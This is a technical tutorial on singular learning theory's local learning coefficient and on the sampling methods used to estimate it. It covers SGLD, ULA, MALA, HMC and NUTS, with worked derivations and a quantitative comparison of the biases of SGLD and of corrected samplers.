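# Metropolis-adjusted Langevin and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for estimating learning coefficients in singular models

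## What is a learning coefficient, and why does estimating it take a sampler?

The learning coefficient, written λ, measures how degenerate a statistical model's loss is near its minimum. It is the exponent that governs how fast the volume of near-optimal parameters shrinks as the tolerance for extra loss goes to zero. In a textbook model with d parameters it equals d/2. In a neural network it can be much smaller, because many changes to the weights don't change the network's outputs. The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models with this kind of degeneracy. Researchers now estimate it for trained networks as a measure of their effective complexity, and changes in the estimate during training accompany changes in a network's behaviour. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) reports that this kind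 of analysis has been applied to language models with as many as 100 million parameters.

At that scale, the estimates come from a sampling algorithm called stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes little compute because it omits a correction that older samplers make.

### Regular and singular models

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions p(x|w), one for each parameter vector w = (w₁, …, w_d). Given n data points X₁, …, X_n, the average loss is

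L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(X_i|w).

The population loss L(w) is the expected value of −log p(X|w) under the distribution that generates the data. Mean squared error and cross-entropy, the usual losses in machine learning, both fit this form. A researcher can compute L_n but has no access to L.

*Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) follows Watanabe in calling a model regular if it meets two conditions. Different parameters must give different distributions, and the Fisher information matrix must be positive definite. This matrix measures how strongly the distribution responds to a small change of w in each direction, so positive definiteness means that every direction produces some response. A model that fails either condition is singular.

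The function f(x) = abx, with parameters a and b, is singular because doubling a and halving b leaves it unchanged. Similarly, in a network of ReLU units (units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through), one can double the weights into a unit and halve the weights out of it without changing the network's output. Murfet and colleagues show that in feedforward ReLU networks the Fisher matrix is degenerate at every nontrivial weight vector. Mixture models, hidden Markov models and Bayesian networks are also singular.

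Much of classical statistics relies on the regular case, where the loss near its minimum is a quadratic bowl and the Bayesian posterior is close to a Gaussian. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for choosing between models, uses that approximation to derive a complexity penalty of (d/2) log n. In a singular model, the minimum can be a whole curve or surface, possibly one that crosses itself, and the Gaussian approximation breaks down. The correct penalty is then λ log n. λ also determines the error of Bayesian prediction on new data, which is λ/n to leading order when the model can represent the true distribution.

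### Volume scaling

Take a minimum w* of the population loss and a small ball around it in which no point has lower loss. For a tolerance ε > 0, let V(ε) be the volume of the points in the ball with L(w) − L(w*) < ε. In a regular model V(ε) ≈ c ε^(d/2), where the constant c depends on the curvature of the bowl. The general law, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted from Watanabe to a single minimum, is

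V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1) as ε → 0.

The exponent λ, always a rational number, is the local learning coefficient (LLC) at w*. The positive integer m is its multiplicity.

Two losses on the plane show how λ can differ. For w₁² + w₂², the points within tolerance form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1, which is d/2. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero along both axes, so its low-loss region is shaped like a cross. Inside the square |w₁|, |w₂| ≤ 1, the area of this region is 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the disc covers less than 0.01% of the square and the cross covers 19%.

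When the loss is a product of even powers, each factor w_j^(2k_j) would by itself give the exponent 1/(2k_j). The smallest of these exponents is λ, and the multiplicity m is the number of factors that attain it. In w₁²w₂⁴ the exponents are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. The model abx, on data whose true slope is zero, has a loss proportional to a²b². Both exponents are 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. For a²b² itself, the area is about 2ε^(1/2)(−log ε), a little more than the exponent alone would suggest.

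The LLC is defined at a point, and it can differ between minima of the same loss. For example, the loss w₁²w₂⁴ behaves like w₁² near (0, 1), where the LLC is 1/2, and like w₂⁴ near (1, 0), where the LLC is 1/4. The global learning coefficient is the smallest LLC among the global minima.

When m = 1, one can read λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify where the good parameters are after halving an already small tolerance. One can also read 2λ as an effective number of parameters, since λ = d′/2 when the loss is quadratic in d′ directions and exactly flat in the others. Murfet and colleagues defend this reading even when 2λ is not a whole number. For example, the loss w₁²w₂⁴ has half a parameter by this count.

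### Why not measure the volume directly?

Algebra gives λ exactly in some cases. The resolution of singularities theorem guarantees a change of variables that turns any analytic loss into a product of powers. These powers, together with how the change of variables stretches volume, determine λ and m. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) works through the loss (ab + c)² + a²b⁴, which comes from a neural network with three parameters, and finds λ = 3/4, half the regular value of 3/2.

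The change of variables is hard to find. Mathematicians have found it for a few families, including some mixture models, restricted Boltzmann machines and deep linear networks, which are products of weight matrices with no nonlinearity. An algorithm that finds λ for any polynomial loss in two parameters appeared only in 2026, in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara). λ also depends on the true distribution, which nobody knows in practice.

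In high dimensions, random points scattered in the ball almost never land within tolerance, so counting the ones that do for several values of ε and taking the slope of log V(ε) against log ε is not a practical way to estimate the learning coefficient. *When you can't count, sample! Computable entropies beyond equilibrium from basin volumes* (2022) includes a test on a cube inside the smallest ball that encloses it. By dimension 30, the cube's volume as estimated from random points is essentially zero, and at dimension 500 the cube fills about 10^−156 of the ball. *Structural analysis of high-dimensional basins of attraction* (2016) reports the same problem for irregular regions, where random points hardly ever reach the places that contribute most to the volume. The problem is worse for the learning coefficient because it concerns the limit of small ε. With λ = 1,000, every halving of ε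 divides the volume by 2^1000, or about 10^301.

Better volume estimators exist, and Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, adapted a fast one to neural networks. In many cases it gives only a lower bound, which they raised by using gradient information to decide where to look. But it estimates the volume of one neighbourhood in which the network behaves similarly, whereas λ is the rate at which such a volume changes with the tolerance.

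### From a volume to an average

Watanabe's method draws parameters with a probability that falls smoothly as the loss rises, then averages their losses, so it doesn't need to measure the volume below a loss threshold. The average is low when low-loss parameters are plentiful, because most draws come from among them. It is higher when they are scarce, because more of the draws come from the more numerous parameters with higher loss.

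The sampler draws from the tempered posterior, which is proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w)) times a prior. When the inverse temperature β is 1, this is the ordinary Bayesian posterior, and a smaller β flattens it.

One dimension is enough to see why the average recovers λ. Let the loss be w^(2k) for some whole number k, with a flat prior. The points with loss below ε fill the interval |w| < ε^(1/(2k)), so V(ε) = 2ε^(1/(2k)) and λ = 1/(2k). Now draw w with density proportional to exp(−nβw^(2k)) and set t = nβw^(2k). Since |w| is proportional to t^λ, the change of variables from w to t contributes a factor t^(λ−1), and t has density proportional to t^(λ−1) e^(−t). That is the gamma distribution with shape λ. Its mean is

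E[nβw^(2k)] = Γ(λ+1)/Γ(λ) = λ = 1/(2k).

The result is exact for every n and every β. It gives 1/2 for a quadratic loss, 1/4 for a quartic and 1/8 for w⁸. The argument uses only the volume available at each level of loss, so it holds in any number of dimensions whenever V(ε) = cε^λ. The variance of t is also λ, so for the quartic loss, single draws scatter around 1/4 with a standard deviation of 1/2, and a usable estimate needs many draws.

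With real data, the exponent contains L_n, but the argument requires L. The random difference between the two matters most near the minimum, where L is nearly flat. Watanabe reduces its effect by setting β = 1/log n. In his proof, the randomness of the data enters through a factor exp(√(βt) ξ), where ξ is random and stays of order one as n grows. This factor approaches 1 as β shrinks, while nβ = n/log n keeps growing, so the distribution still concentrates around the minimum. With a million data points, β is about 0.072 and nβ is about 72,000.

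Watanabe proved that at this temperature

E[nL_n(w)] = nL_n(w₀) + λ log n + U_n √(λ log n / 2) + O(1),

where the expectation is over the tempered posterior, w₀ minimises the population loss and U_n is a random variable with mean zero. Dividing by log n and rearranging gives the estimator

λ̂(w*) = nβ ( E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*) ), with β = 1/log n.

The estimate's random error from the U_n term shrinks slowly, as 1/√(log n). A variant averages nL_n at two temperatures 1/β and divides the difference between the averages by the difference in temperature. This also converges to λ and doesn't require L_n(w*). In this form, λ is a kind of heat capacity, the amount by which the expected total loss rises per unit of temperature.

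### Keeping the samples near one minimum

Watanabe's theorem is about a whole parameter space, which he assumes to be compact. Someone studying a trained network wants the coefficient at the particular minimum that training reached. One could confine the samples to a ball around w*, but a hard boundary is awkward for a sampler. Lau and colleagues replaced it with a localising prior, a Gaussian pull of strength γ towards w*, so that the distribution becomes

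p(w) ∝ exp( −nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² ).

If γ is too large, the pull toward w* outweighs the loss, and the samples carry little information about the geometry. If it is too small, the samples may move to a region where the loss is lower than at w*, which can make λ̂ negative. Lau and colleagues advise keeping γ between 1 and 10 for problematic chains.

Watanabe's proofs extend to the localised distribution and show that the average recovers some coefficient. Lau and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that this coefficient equals the LLC under suitable conditions on γ. Their experiments agree with the conjecture. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) applies the same estimator, with the same Gaussian pull, to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

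### Drawing the samples

The remaining term is the expectation E[L_n(w)], an average over a space with as many dimensions as the network has weights. It has no general formula, and a grid fine enough to approximate it would need impossibly many points. The standard tool is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which generates a chain of random points, each depending on the one before. We choose the rule for moving between points so that the distribution we want to average over, called the target, is the chain's stationary distribution. This means that if a point follows the target distribution, the next point does too. The early points reflect where the chain started, so we discard them as burn-in and average L_n(w) over the rest.

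The rule that Lau and colleagues use is SGLD, which goes back to Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*. Applied to the localised posterior, with step size h, it reads

w_(t+1) = w_t − (h/2) [ nβ ∇L_m(w_t) + γ(w_t − w*) ] + ξ_t.

Here L_m is the average loss on a minibatch, a random subset of m data points that changes at every step, and ξ_t is Gaussian noise with variance h in each coordinate. The bracketed term moves w downhill on the loss and back towards w*. Without ξ_t, this would be ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The noise keeps the chain moving, and its variance is matched to the size of the gradient step so that, for very small h, the chain's points follow the posterior distribution.

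Minibatches make the method computationally practical. Lau and colleagues tested it on deep linear networks of roughly 100,000 to 100 million parameters, using a million data points and minibatches of 500, so each gradient used 0.05% of the data. They also estimated E[L_n(w)] from the same minibatch losses, which avoided a separate pass over the data, and kept only the last tenth of each chain.

SGLD samples from the posterior only approximately. Its finite step size introduces a numerical error, and its minibatch gradients add randomness beyond the noise it injects deliberately. Older samplers correct the numerical error with an acceptance step, which accepts or rejects each proposed move but requires the loss on all n data points. Welling and Teh omitted this step because their step sizes shrink towards zero during the run. The variance of the minibatch noise is proportional to h², where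 h is the step size, and that of the injected noise is proportional to h. As h falls, the injected noise therefore dominates, and the fraction of moves that an acceptance step would reject approaches zero. This argument doesn't apply to LLC estimation when the step size stays fixed, as it normally does.

The known convergence proofs for SGLD do not fill the gap either. Hitchcock and Hoogland surveyed them and found that they rest on assumptions that deep linear networks of two or more layers provably violate. Lau and colleagues still obtained accurate estimates on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where the true coefficients are known. For most networks the true coefficient is unknown, and Hitchcock and Hoogland warn that when the step size is too large, SGLD can return plausible but wrong estimates with no obvious sign of trouble. Without a guarantee that SGLD samples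 the right distribution, it is unclear whether its estimates can be trusted.

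## How do MALA, HMC and NUTS work?

SGLD lacks an acceptance step, and adding one makes the target a stationary distribution of the chain at any step size. The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) and the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS) all accept or reject proposed moves using the loss on the full data set. MALA proposes the same kind of move as SGLD but computes the gradient on all the data. HMC combines many small steps into one long move, and NUTS is a form of HMC that sets the length of that move automatically.

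Write the target as π(w) ∝ exp(−U(w)). For the localised posterior,

U(w) = nβL_n(w) + (γ/2)‖w − w*‖².

None of these samplers needs the constant that makes π integrate to one.

### The Langevin diffusion and ULA

Langevin samplers approximate a process in continuous time, the Langevin diffusion:

dw = −½ ∇U(w) dt + dB.

Here B is Brownian motion, the limit of a random walk with ever smaller and more frequent steps. If w has density π, the gradient term carries probability at the rate −½π∇U, and the noise carries it from dense to sparse regions at the rate −½∇π. Since ∇π = −π∇U, the two flows cancel at every point, so π is stationary.

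A computer has to move in finite steps. The simplest scheme holds the gradient fixed for a time ε and then recomputes it:

w′ = w − (ε/2)∇U(w) + √ε z,

where z is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. This is the unadjusted Langevin algorithm (ULA), which is SGLD with full-batch gradients. (The SGLD rule above wrote h for the step size ε. From here on, h is the step size of HMC.) Dwivedi, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Log-concave sampling*, trace ULA back at least to a 1981 paper by Parisi.

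The true gradient changes during the step, and ULA ignores the change. A quadratic shows the consequence. Let U(w) = w²/2 in one dimension, so that the target is a Gaussian with variance 1. Each ULA step multiplies w by 1 − ε/2 and adds noise of variance ε. The stationary variance v therefore solves v = (1 − ε/2)²v + ε, which gives

v = 1/(1 − ε/4).

At ε = 0.1 the variance is 1.026, and at ε = 1 it is 1.333. For ε ≥ 4 there is no stationary distribution. At smaller step sizes, a longer run doesn't remove the bias, because the chain converges to the wrong distribution. Shrinking the step size towards zero during the run, as Welling and Teh did, can remove it.

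For some targets, such as the one with U(w) = w⁴, no fixed step size is small enough to keep ULA stable. Without the noise, a ULA step sends w to w(1 − 2εw²), which is further from zero than w whenever |w| > 1/√ε. From 2/√ε the step goes to −14/√ε, and the next one overshoots much further. However small ε is, the noise will eventually carry the chain into this region. Roberts and Rosenthal (1995), in *Optimal scaling of discrete approximations to Langevin diffusions*, give this kind of failure as the reason to add an acceptance step.

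### MALA

MALA treats the ULA step as a proposal. The proposed point w′ has a Gaussian density centred on the end of the gradient step:

q(w′|w) = (2πε)^(−d/2) exp( −‖w′ − w + (ε/2)∇U(w)‖² / (2ε) ).

(The π in the prefactor is the number, not the target.) MALA accepts the proposal with probability

α(w, w′) = min{ 1, π(w′) q(w|w′) / ( π(w) q(w′|w) ) }.

The sampler draws a uniform random number between 0 and 1 and accepts the proposal if the number is below α. After a rejection, the chain stays at w, and w counts again in the average.

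The ratio π(w′)/π(w) favours moves to points with higher density. The ratio q(w|w′)/q(w′|w) corrects for asymmetry in the proposal. Langevin proposals drift towards higher density, so a move in that direction is usually more likely to be proposed than its reverse, and without the correction the chain would make too many such moves.

To see why π is now stationary, multiply the density at w by the rate of accepted moves from w to w′:

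π(w) q(w′|w) α(w, w′) = min{ π(w) q(w′|w), π(w′) q(w|w′) }.

Swapping w and w′ leaves the right-hand side unchanged. So if the chain's current point follows π, moves from w to w′ are as frequent as moves from w′ to w. This property, called detailed balance, implies that as much probability enters any region as leaves it. Since the chain stays at its current point when a move is rejected, rejections don't alter this balance, and the next point also follows π.

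The argument holds for any step size ε and any proposal q that allows each move to be reversed, not just the Langevin one. A poor proposal makes the chain slow, but π remains stationary.

The correction needs the loss and the gradient at w′ on all n data points. If MALA accepts w′, the next step reuses both, so each step needs only one new full-batch evaluation. That evaluation uses 2,000 times as much data as a minibatch in Lau and colleagues' work. In *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, Neal (2011) credits MALA to Rossky, Doll and Friedman, who proposed it in 1978 for physical simulations.

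### One MALA step by hand

Return to U(w) = w²/2, whose gradient is w. Let ε = 1 and let the chain be at w = 1.

1. The gradient step moves to 1 − ½ × 1 = 0.5.
2. Suppose the Gaussian draw is z = 1.2. The proposal is w′ = 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7.
3. U rises from 0.5 to 1.445, so log[π(w′)/π(w)] = −0.945.
4. The forward proposal was 1.2 from its centre. Up to a constant, log q(w′|w) = −1.2²/2 = −0.72.
5. A proposal from 1.7 would have its centre at 0.85, which is 0.15 from the old point. Up to the same constant, log q(w|w′) = −0.15²/2 = −0.01125.
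6. The log of the whole ratio is −0.945 − 0.01125 + 0.72 = −0.23625, so α = exp(−0.23625) ≈ 0.79.

If the uniform random number is 0.6, the chain moves to 1.7. If it is 0.85, the chain records 1 again.

For this target the algebra simplifies to

α = min{ 1, exp( −(ε/8)(w′² − w²) ) }.

MALA accepts every move towards the centre and rejects some moves away from it. ULA's stationary density here is proportional to exp(−(1 − ε/4)w²/2), which is the target multiplied by exp(εw²/8). The acceptance rule removes exactly this extra factor, which reduces the variance from 1.333 to 1.

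A program that left out the two q terms would accept the move to 1.7 with probability exp(−0.945) ≈ 0.39. It would also sample the wrong distribution, a Gaussian with variance 4/7 ≈ 0.57, because the proposal and the acceptance rule would both favour low U, in effect applying the loss twice. Smaller steps would not fix this, since the variance tends to 1/2 as ε goes to zero.

### HMC

MALA draws fresh noise at every step, so its moves have no consistent direction. After K steps of typical length √ε, the chain has travelled only about √(Kε). HMC gives w a momentum, which keeps it moving in a similar direction for many steps.

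Neal's picture is a frictionless puck sliding over a surface whose height is U(w). The puck has a position w and a momentum p, a vector with as many coordinates as w. Its total energy is

H(w, p) = U(w) + ‖p‖²/2.

The joint density exp(−H) is the product of exp(−U(w)) and a standard Gaussian density for p, so sampling pairs (w, p) from it and ignoring p gives samples of w from π.

The puck moves according to Hamilton's equations, dw/dt = p and dp/dt = −∇U(w). H stays constant along the path because U changes at rate ∇U·p and the kinetic energy changes at rate −p·∇U, so the two changes cancel. The motion also preserves volume in the space of pairs (w, p), and it is reversible, so flipping the sign of p makes the puck retrace its path.

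HMC follows the path approximately with the leapfrog integrator. One step of size h consists of three updates:

p½ = p − (h/2)∇U(w)

w′ = w + h p½

p′ = p½ − (h/2)∇U(w′).

Each leapfrog update shifts either the position or the momentum by an amount that depends only on the other, so it preserves volume exactly. The sequence of updates is also symmetric, so flipping the final momentum and running the same steps again leads back to the start. Of the three properties of the true motion, leapfrog therefore keeps volume preservation and reversibility exactly, while the energy drifts.

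Simpler integrators do worse than leapfrog. For U(w) = w²/2, the true path is a circle in the plane of w and p. Euler's method, which updates both variables from their old values, multiplies the radius by √(1 + h²) at every step. With h = 0.3, the radius grows 2.4-fold in 20 steps. In Neal's plot of the same test, the leapfrog path is indistinguishable from the circle. The leapfrog path stays bounded at h = 1.2 and becomes unstable only near h = 2. For a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the limit is h = 2σ, so the target's narrowest direction limits the step size in every direction.

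One iteration of HMC goes as follows:

1. Draw a new momentum p from the standard Gaussian.
2. Take K leapfrog steps from (w, p) to reach (w′, p′).
3. Accept w′ with probability min{1, exp(H(w, p) − H(w′, p′))}, and otherwise stay at w.

The acceptance rule has no q terms. HMC formally flips the sign of the final momentum and proposes (w′, −p′), from which the same K steps lead back to w. *Understanding the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo through its Physics Fundamentals and Examples* (2025) explains that without this flip the reverse move would not exist and the acceptance ratio would not be valid. Programs can omit the flip because H is the same for p′ and −p′ and the next iteration replaces the momentum. Volume preservation matters because a map that changed volume would add a determinant to the ratio, and that determinant could be infeasible to compute.

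If leapfrog conserved energy exactly, HMC would accept every proposal. In one of Neal's examples, a two-dimensional Gaussian with correlation 0.95, 25 steps of size 0.25 end with an energy error of +0.41, which gives an acceptance probability of exp(−0.41) = 0.66. If the step size is below the stability limit, the error usually doesn't grow with the number of steps, so HMC can propose distant points and still accept most of them. Without fresh momentum, H would stay nearly constant and U(w) could never rise above the initial value of H.

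MALA is HMC with K = 1. Substituting the first leapfrog update into the second gives

w′ = w − (h²/2)∇U(w) + h p.

With p standard Gaussian, this is the Langevin proposal with ε = h². The energy rule also reproduces the MALA acceptance ratio, because the forward proposal density q(w′|w) is proportional to exp(−‖p‖²/2) and the reverse density q(w|w′) is proportional to exp(−‖p′‖²/2). In the hand calculation, with h = 1 and p = 1.2, leapfrog ends at w′ = 1.7 with p′ = −0.15. The energy rises from 1.22 to 1.45625, an error of 0.23625, as before.

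Longer trajectories help most when some directions are much wider than others. Neal compared HMC with random-walk Metropolis on a 100-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviations from 0.01 to 1.00. Random-walk Metropolis proposes moves by adding noise to w, without using the gradient. HMC took 150 leapfrog steps per iteration, with h around 0.013. At equal computing time, HMC's errors in the estimated means were about ten times smaller, except for the few narrowest variables.

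HMC moves in a random walk, as MALA does, if the number of steps K is too small, while too large a K makes the trajectory double back and wastes gradient evaluations. In the 100-dimensional test, fixing the step size h at exactly 0.013 made the variables with standard deviations near 0.31 and 0.62 change slowly, because 150 steps took them through almost a full cycle and almost half a cycle, respectively. Neal had drawn h at random for each trajectory to avoid this.

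### NUTS and the warm-up phase

*The No-U-Turn Sampler* (Hoffman and Gelman, 2011) removed the need to choose K. A trajectory is long enough when going further would bring it back towards its start w₀. This happens when (w − w₀)·p, the rate of change of half the squared distance from w₀, becomes negative. Stopping as soon as it does would make the moves irreversible, because a trajectory run in reverse from the stopping point might stop somewhere else. The chain might then converge to the wrong distribution.

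NUTS avoids the problem by extending the trajectory in both directions. It takes one leapfrog step forwards or backwards in time, chosen at random, then two more steps in a random direction, then four, then eight. After j doublings there are 2^j states, including the start. Starting from any of them would have produced the same trajectory with the same probability, 2^(−j).

Let w⁻ and w⁺ be the two ends of the trajectory in time, with momenta p⁻ and p⁺. Doubling stops when

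(w⁺ − w⁻)·p⁻ < 0 or (w⁺ − w⁻)·p⁺ < 0,

which means that extending one of the ends would bring the two closer together. NUTS applies the same test to the shorter segments formed by earlier doublings. If a segment inside the newest half fails, NUTS discards that whole half, because a trajectory started there would have stopped too early to produce all the states.

Next, NUTS selects one of the remaining states. At the start of the iteration it draws a threshold u uniformly between 0 and exp(−H), where H is the energy of the starting state. A later state with energy H′ is eligible only if exp(−H′) is at least u, which happens with probability min{1, exp(H − H′)}, the HMC acceptance probability. The simplest version of NUTS picks uniformly among the eligible states. Hoffman and Gelman's refined version is more likely to pick from the more recently added half, which gives longer jumps and still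 leaves the target stationary.

NUTS also stops extending the trajectory when the energy error becomes very large (the recommended limit is 1,000). This is now called a divergent transition. An iteration with j doublings requires 2^j − 1 gradient evaluations, so ten doublings require 1,023.

Hoffman and Gelman compared NUTS with HMC on four targets: a 250-dimensional Gaussian, two logistic regressions on credit data and a 3,001-dimensional model of stock-market volatility. They measured effective sample size (the number of independent draws that would give the same precision) per gradient evaluation. NUTS did at least as well as HMC with a well-chosen trajectory length, even though the comparison didn't count the gradient evaluations used to find that length.

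Hoffman and Gelman set the step size h automatically during a warm-up phase. After each iteration, the program compares the acceptance probability with a target such as 0.65. It raises h if acceptance has been too high and lowers it if too low, with adjustments that shrink over time. NUTS has no single accept-or-reject decision, so the program averages the probabilities over the states in the last doubling. In their experiments, h settled within a few hundred iterations, except on the volatility model. At the end of warm-up, the program freezes h and discards the samples drawn so far, because the detailed balance argument doesn't apply while h depends on the chain's history.

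HMC can also use warm-up draws to set a mass matrix M, which rescales the parameters. The kinetic energy becomes pᵀM⁻¹p/2, and HMC draws p with covariance M. If Σ is an estimate of the target's covariance, setting M = Σ⁻¹ has the same effect as changing coordinates so that the target has about the same width in every direction. With a good estimate, HMC can reach a nearly independent point on a Gaussian target in a few leapfrog steps. A full matrix has d² entries, which is too many for a large network. A diagonal matrix has only d, but it adjusts the scale of each parameter and ignores correlations. Both kinds apply the same rescaling everywhere, so neither can adapt to a valley whose direction or width changes from place to place.

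### Step size, dimension and acceptance rate

Small steps waste computation, and large steps cause more proposals to be rejected. For an idealised class of target distributions, theory gives the best step size and shows how it changes with the number of parameters.

Let Δ be the energy error of a proposal, H(w′, p′) − H(w, p). Neal's informal derivation starts from the identity E[exp(−Δ)] = 1, which holds when the chain is at its stationary distribution. For small errors, expanding the exponential gives E[Δ] ≈ E[Δ²]/2, so the average error is positive and of the same order as a typical squared error. If the target has d independent coordinates, their errors add, and the average total error is d times the average for one coordinate.

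Over an HMC trajectory of fixed duration, the leapfrog error per coordinate is of order h². The total error across all d coordinates then has an average of order d·h⁴, so h must scale as d^(−1/4) to keep that average constant. For MALA's single step, the error per coordinate is of order h³. The average total error is then of order d·h⁶ = d·ε³, where ε = h², so ε must scale as d^(−1/3).

With many coordinates, the total error is approximately Gaussian. If its mean is μ, its variance is 2μ, and the average acceptance rate is

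a = 2Φ(−√(μ/2)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The cost of a nearly independent sample is proportional to 1/(ah) for HMC and to 1/(aε) for MALA. Minimising these costs gives acceptance rates of 0.651 and 0.574, whatever the shape of the individual coordinates. Roberts and Rosenthal proved the result for MALA, and Beskos, Pillai and colleagues (2010), in *Optimal tuning of the Hybrid Monte-Carlo Algorithm*, proved the one for HMC.

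| Sampler | Scaling of the step | Steps to cross the target | Best acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-walk Metropolis | proposal variance ∝ d^(−1) | ∝ d | 0.234 |
| MALA | ε ∝ d^(−1/3) | ∝ d^(1/3) | 0.574 |
| HMC | h ∝ d^(−1/4) | ∝ d^(1/4) | 0.651 |

Going from a thousand parameters to 100 million would shrink ε by a factor of 46 and h by a factor of 18. The number of steps would grow by the same factors, and each step would also take more compute in the larger model.

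The proofs rely on the strong assumptions that the coordinates are independent and identically distributed, that their number tends to infinity, and that the chain starts at its stationary distribution. Roberts and Rosenthal also assume that the log density has eight derivatives, a gradient that changes at a bounded rate, and finite moments of every order. Beskos and colleagues assume that the derivatives of ∇U are bounded, so U grows at most quadratically. If U grows faster, leapfrog with a fixed step is unstable far from the centre.

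Some of these conditions can be relaxed. *Optimal scaling of MALA for nonlinear regression* (Breyer, Piccioni and Scarlatti, 2004) derives the d^(−1/3) law for the posteriors of a class of nonlinear regression models, whose parameters are not independent. Smoothness matters more than independence. In simulations by Roberts and Rosenthal with kinks in the log density, the scaling behaviour looked very different, and the best acceptance rate was probably below 0.574.

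The exact acceptance rate is not critical. Roberts and Rosenthal found that MALA remains fairly efficient at rates between about 0.4 and 0.8, and that the best rate in one dimension is above 0.7. For HMC, Beskos and colleagues expected the best rate in finite dimensions to exceed 0.651, and their tests on a product of 100,000 Gaussians were consistent with this. *Geometric integrators and the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo method* (2017) recommends raising the step size h when the observed rate is well above 65% and lowering it when the rate is well below.

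Even simple singular models can break the assumptions behind the target acceptance rates. The squared loss of a two-layer linear network is a polynomial of degree four in the weights, so it grows faster than quadratically in some directions. The layers also multiply each other, so the weights are not independent. For such a model, acceptance rates of 0.574 for MALA and 0.651 for HMC are reasonable starting values for tuning, but there is no proof that they are optimal.

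### What "exact in the limit" means

Detailed balance guarantees that if a chain's current point follows π, its later points will too, but in practice an LLC chain starts at a single point, w*. If the chain can reach every region of positive probability from there, the average of L_n(w) over the run converges to its expectation under π as the number of steps goes to infinity. "Exact in the limit" refers only to this convergence, which does not bound the error after any finite number of steps.

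The condition about reaching every region can fail even when detailed balance holds. For example, when HMC runs on U(w) = w²/2 with h = 1 and K = 6, each leapfrog step is exactly one sixth of a full cycle, so every trajectory ends where it began. The energy error is zero and HMC accepts every proposal, but the chain never moves. If it starts at the minimum, λ̂ stays at 0, although the true value is 1/2. Varying h or K at random solves this problem.

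A chain that converges may still be far from its limit when the run ends. Suppose MALA starts at the minimum of the same U with ε = 0.0001 and runs for 1,000 steps. It accepts practically every proposal but barely begins to spread out. The average of U over the run, which is the estimate of λ in this example, has an expected value of about 0.024. The chain would need around 20,000 steps just to become mostly independent of its starting point. ULA with the same step size would give almost the same answer, because there is hardly any discretisation error to correct.

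## Which errors does the acceptance step remove, and which remain?

An LLC estimate can have two kinds of error. Sampler error occurs when the chain samples a distribution other than the localised posterior. Estimator error is the difference between λ̂ and λ that remains even when the expectation E[L_n(w)] is exact, so no sampler can remove it.

### Sampler error in one quadratic direction

In a direction where the loss is quadratic with its minimum at w* = 0, the correct contribution to λ̂ is ½. The negative log posterior in this direction is U(w) = aw²/2, up to a constant, where a is its curvature. If the localising prior is weak, a is nβ times the curvature of the loss, and the contribution to λ̂ is E[U] = av/2, where v is the variance of the samples.

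For curvature 1, ULA's stationary variance was 1/(1 − ε/4). For curvature a it becomes v = 1/(a(1 − εa/4)), and the contribution is

½ / (1 − εa/4).

At εa = 0.4 this is 0.556, 11% too high. The error is always upward and is largest in the most sharply curved directions.

SGLD adds minibatch noise. Let s² be the variance of the noise in the gradient of U. The step multiplies this noise by ε/2, which adds ε²s²/4 to the injected variance ε. The contribution becomes

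½ (1 + εs²/4) / (1 − εa/4).

A corrected sampler computes gradients on all the data, so s = 0, and its acceptance step removes the factor 1/(1 − εa/4). Once the chain has converged, the contribution is exactly ½ at any step size.

The minibatch term can be much larger than the discretisation term. If one data point's gradient has variance σ², a minibatch of m points gives s² = (nβ)²σ²/m. When the model can represent the true distribution, σ² at the minimum equals the curvature of the population loss, by a standard identity for the Fisher information. Then s² = a·nβ/m, so the noise term εs²/4 is nβ/m times the discretisation term εa/4. With a million data points and minibatches of 500, as in the larger experiments of Lau and colleagues, nβ/m is about 145. The table gives the contribution of one direction in that case, for which the correct value is 0.5 throughout.

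| εa | ULA | SGLD, nβ/m = 145 | Corrected sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.556 | 8.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.04 | 0.505 | 1.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.004 | 0.5005 | 0.573 | 0.5 |
| 0.0004 | 0.50005 | 0.507 | 0.5 |

A step small enough to bring ULA within 0.1% of the right answer leaves SGLD 15% too high.

These figures seem hard to square with the accurate SGLD estimates that Lau and colleagues obtained on deep linear networks. Part of the explanation is probably their data. They set each output to exactly y = f(x, w*), with no noise. Under squared loss, a data point's gradient is proportional to its residual, so every gradient is zero at w*, and minibatch noise appears only as the chain moves away. For linear regression on d independent standard Gaussian inputs with noiseless outputs, the same calculation gives a contribution per direction of

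½ / (1 − (εa/4)(1 + (d+1)/m)).

With minibatches of 500, the gradient noise is negligible for a handful of inputs and roughly doubles the discretisation bias at 500 inputs. It doesn't introduce the factor nβ/m. Noiseless data are therefore a favourable test for SGLD. A language model is closer to the noisy case, since even a perfect model can't predict the next word with certainty.

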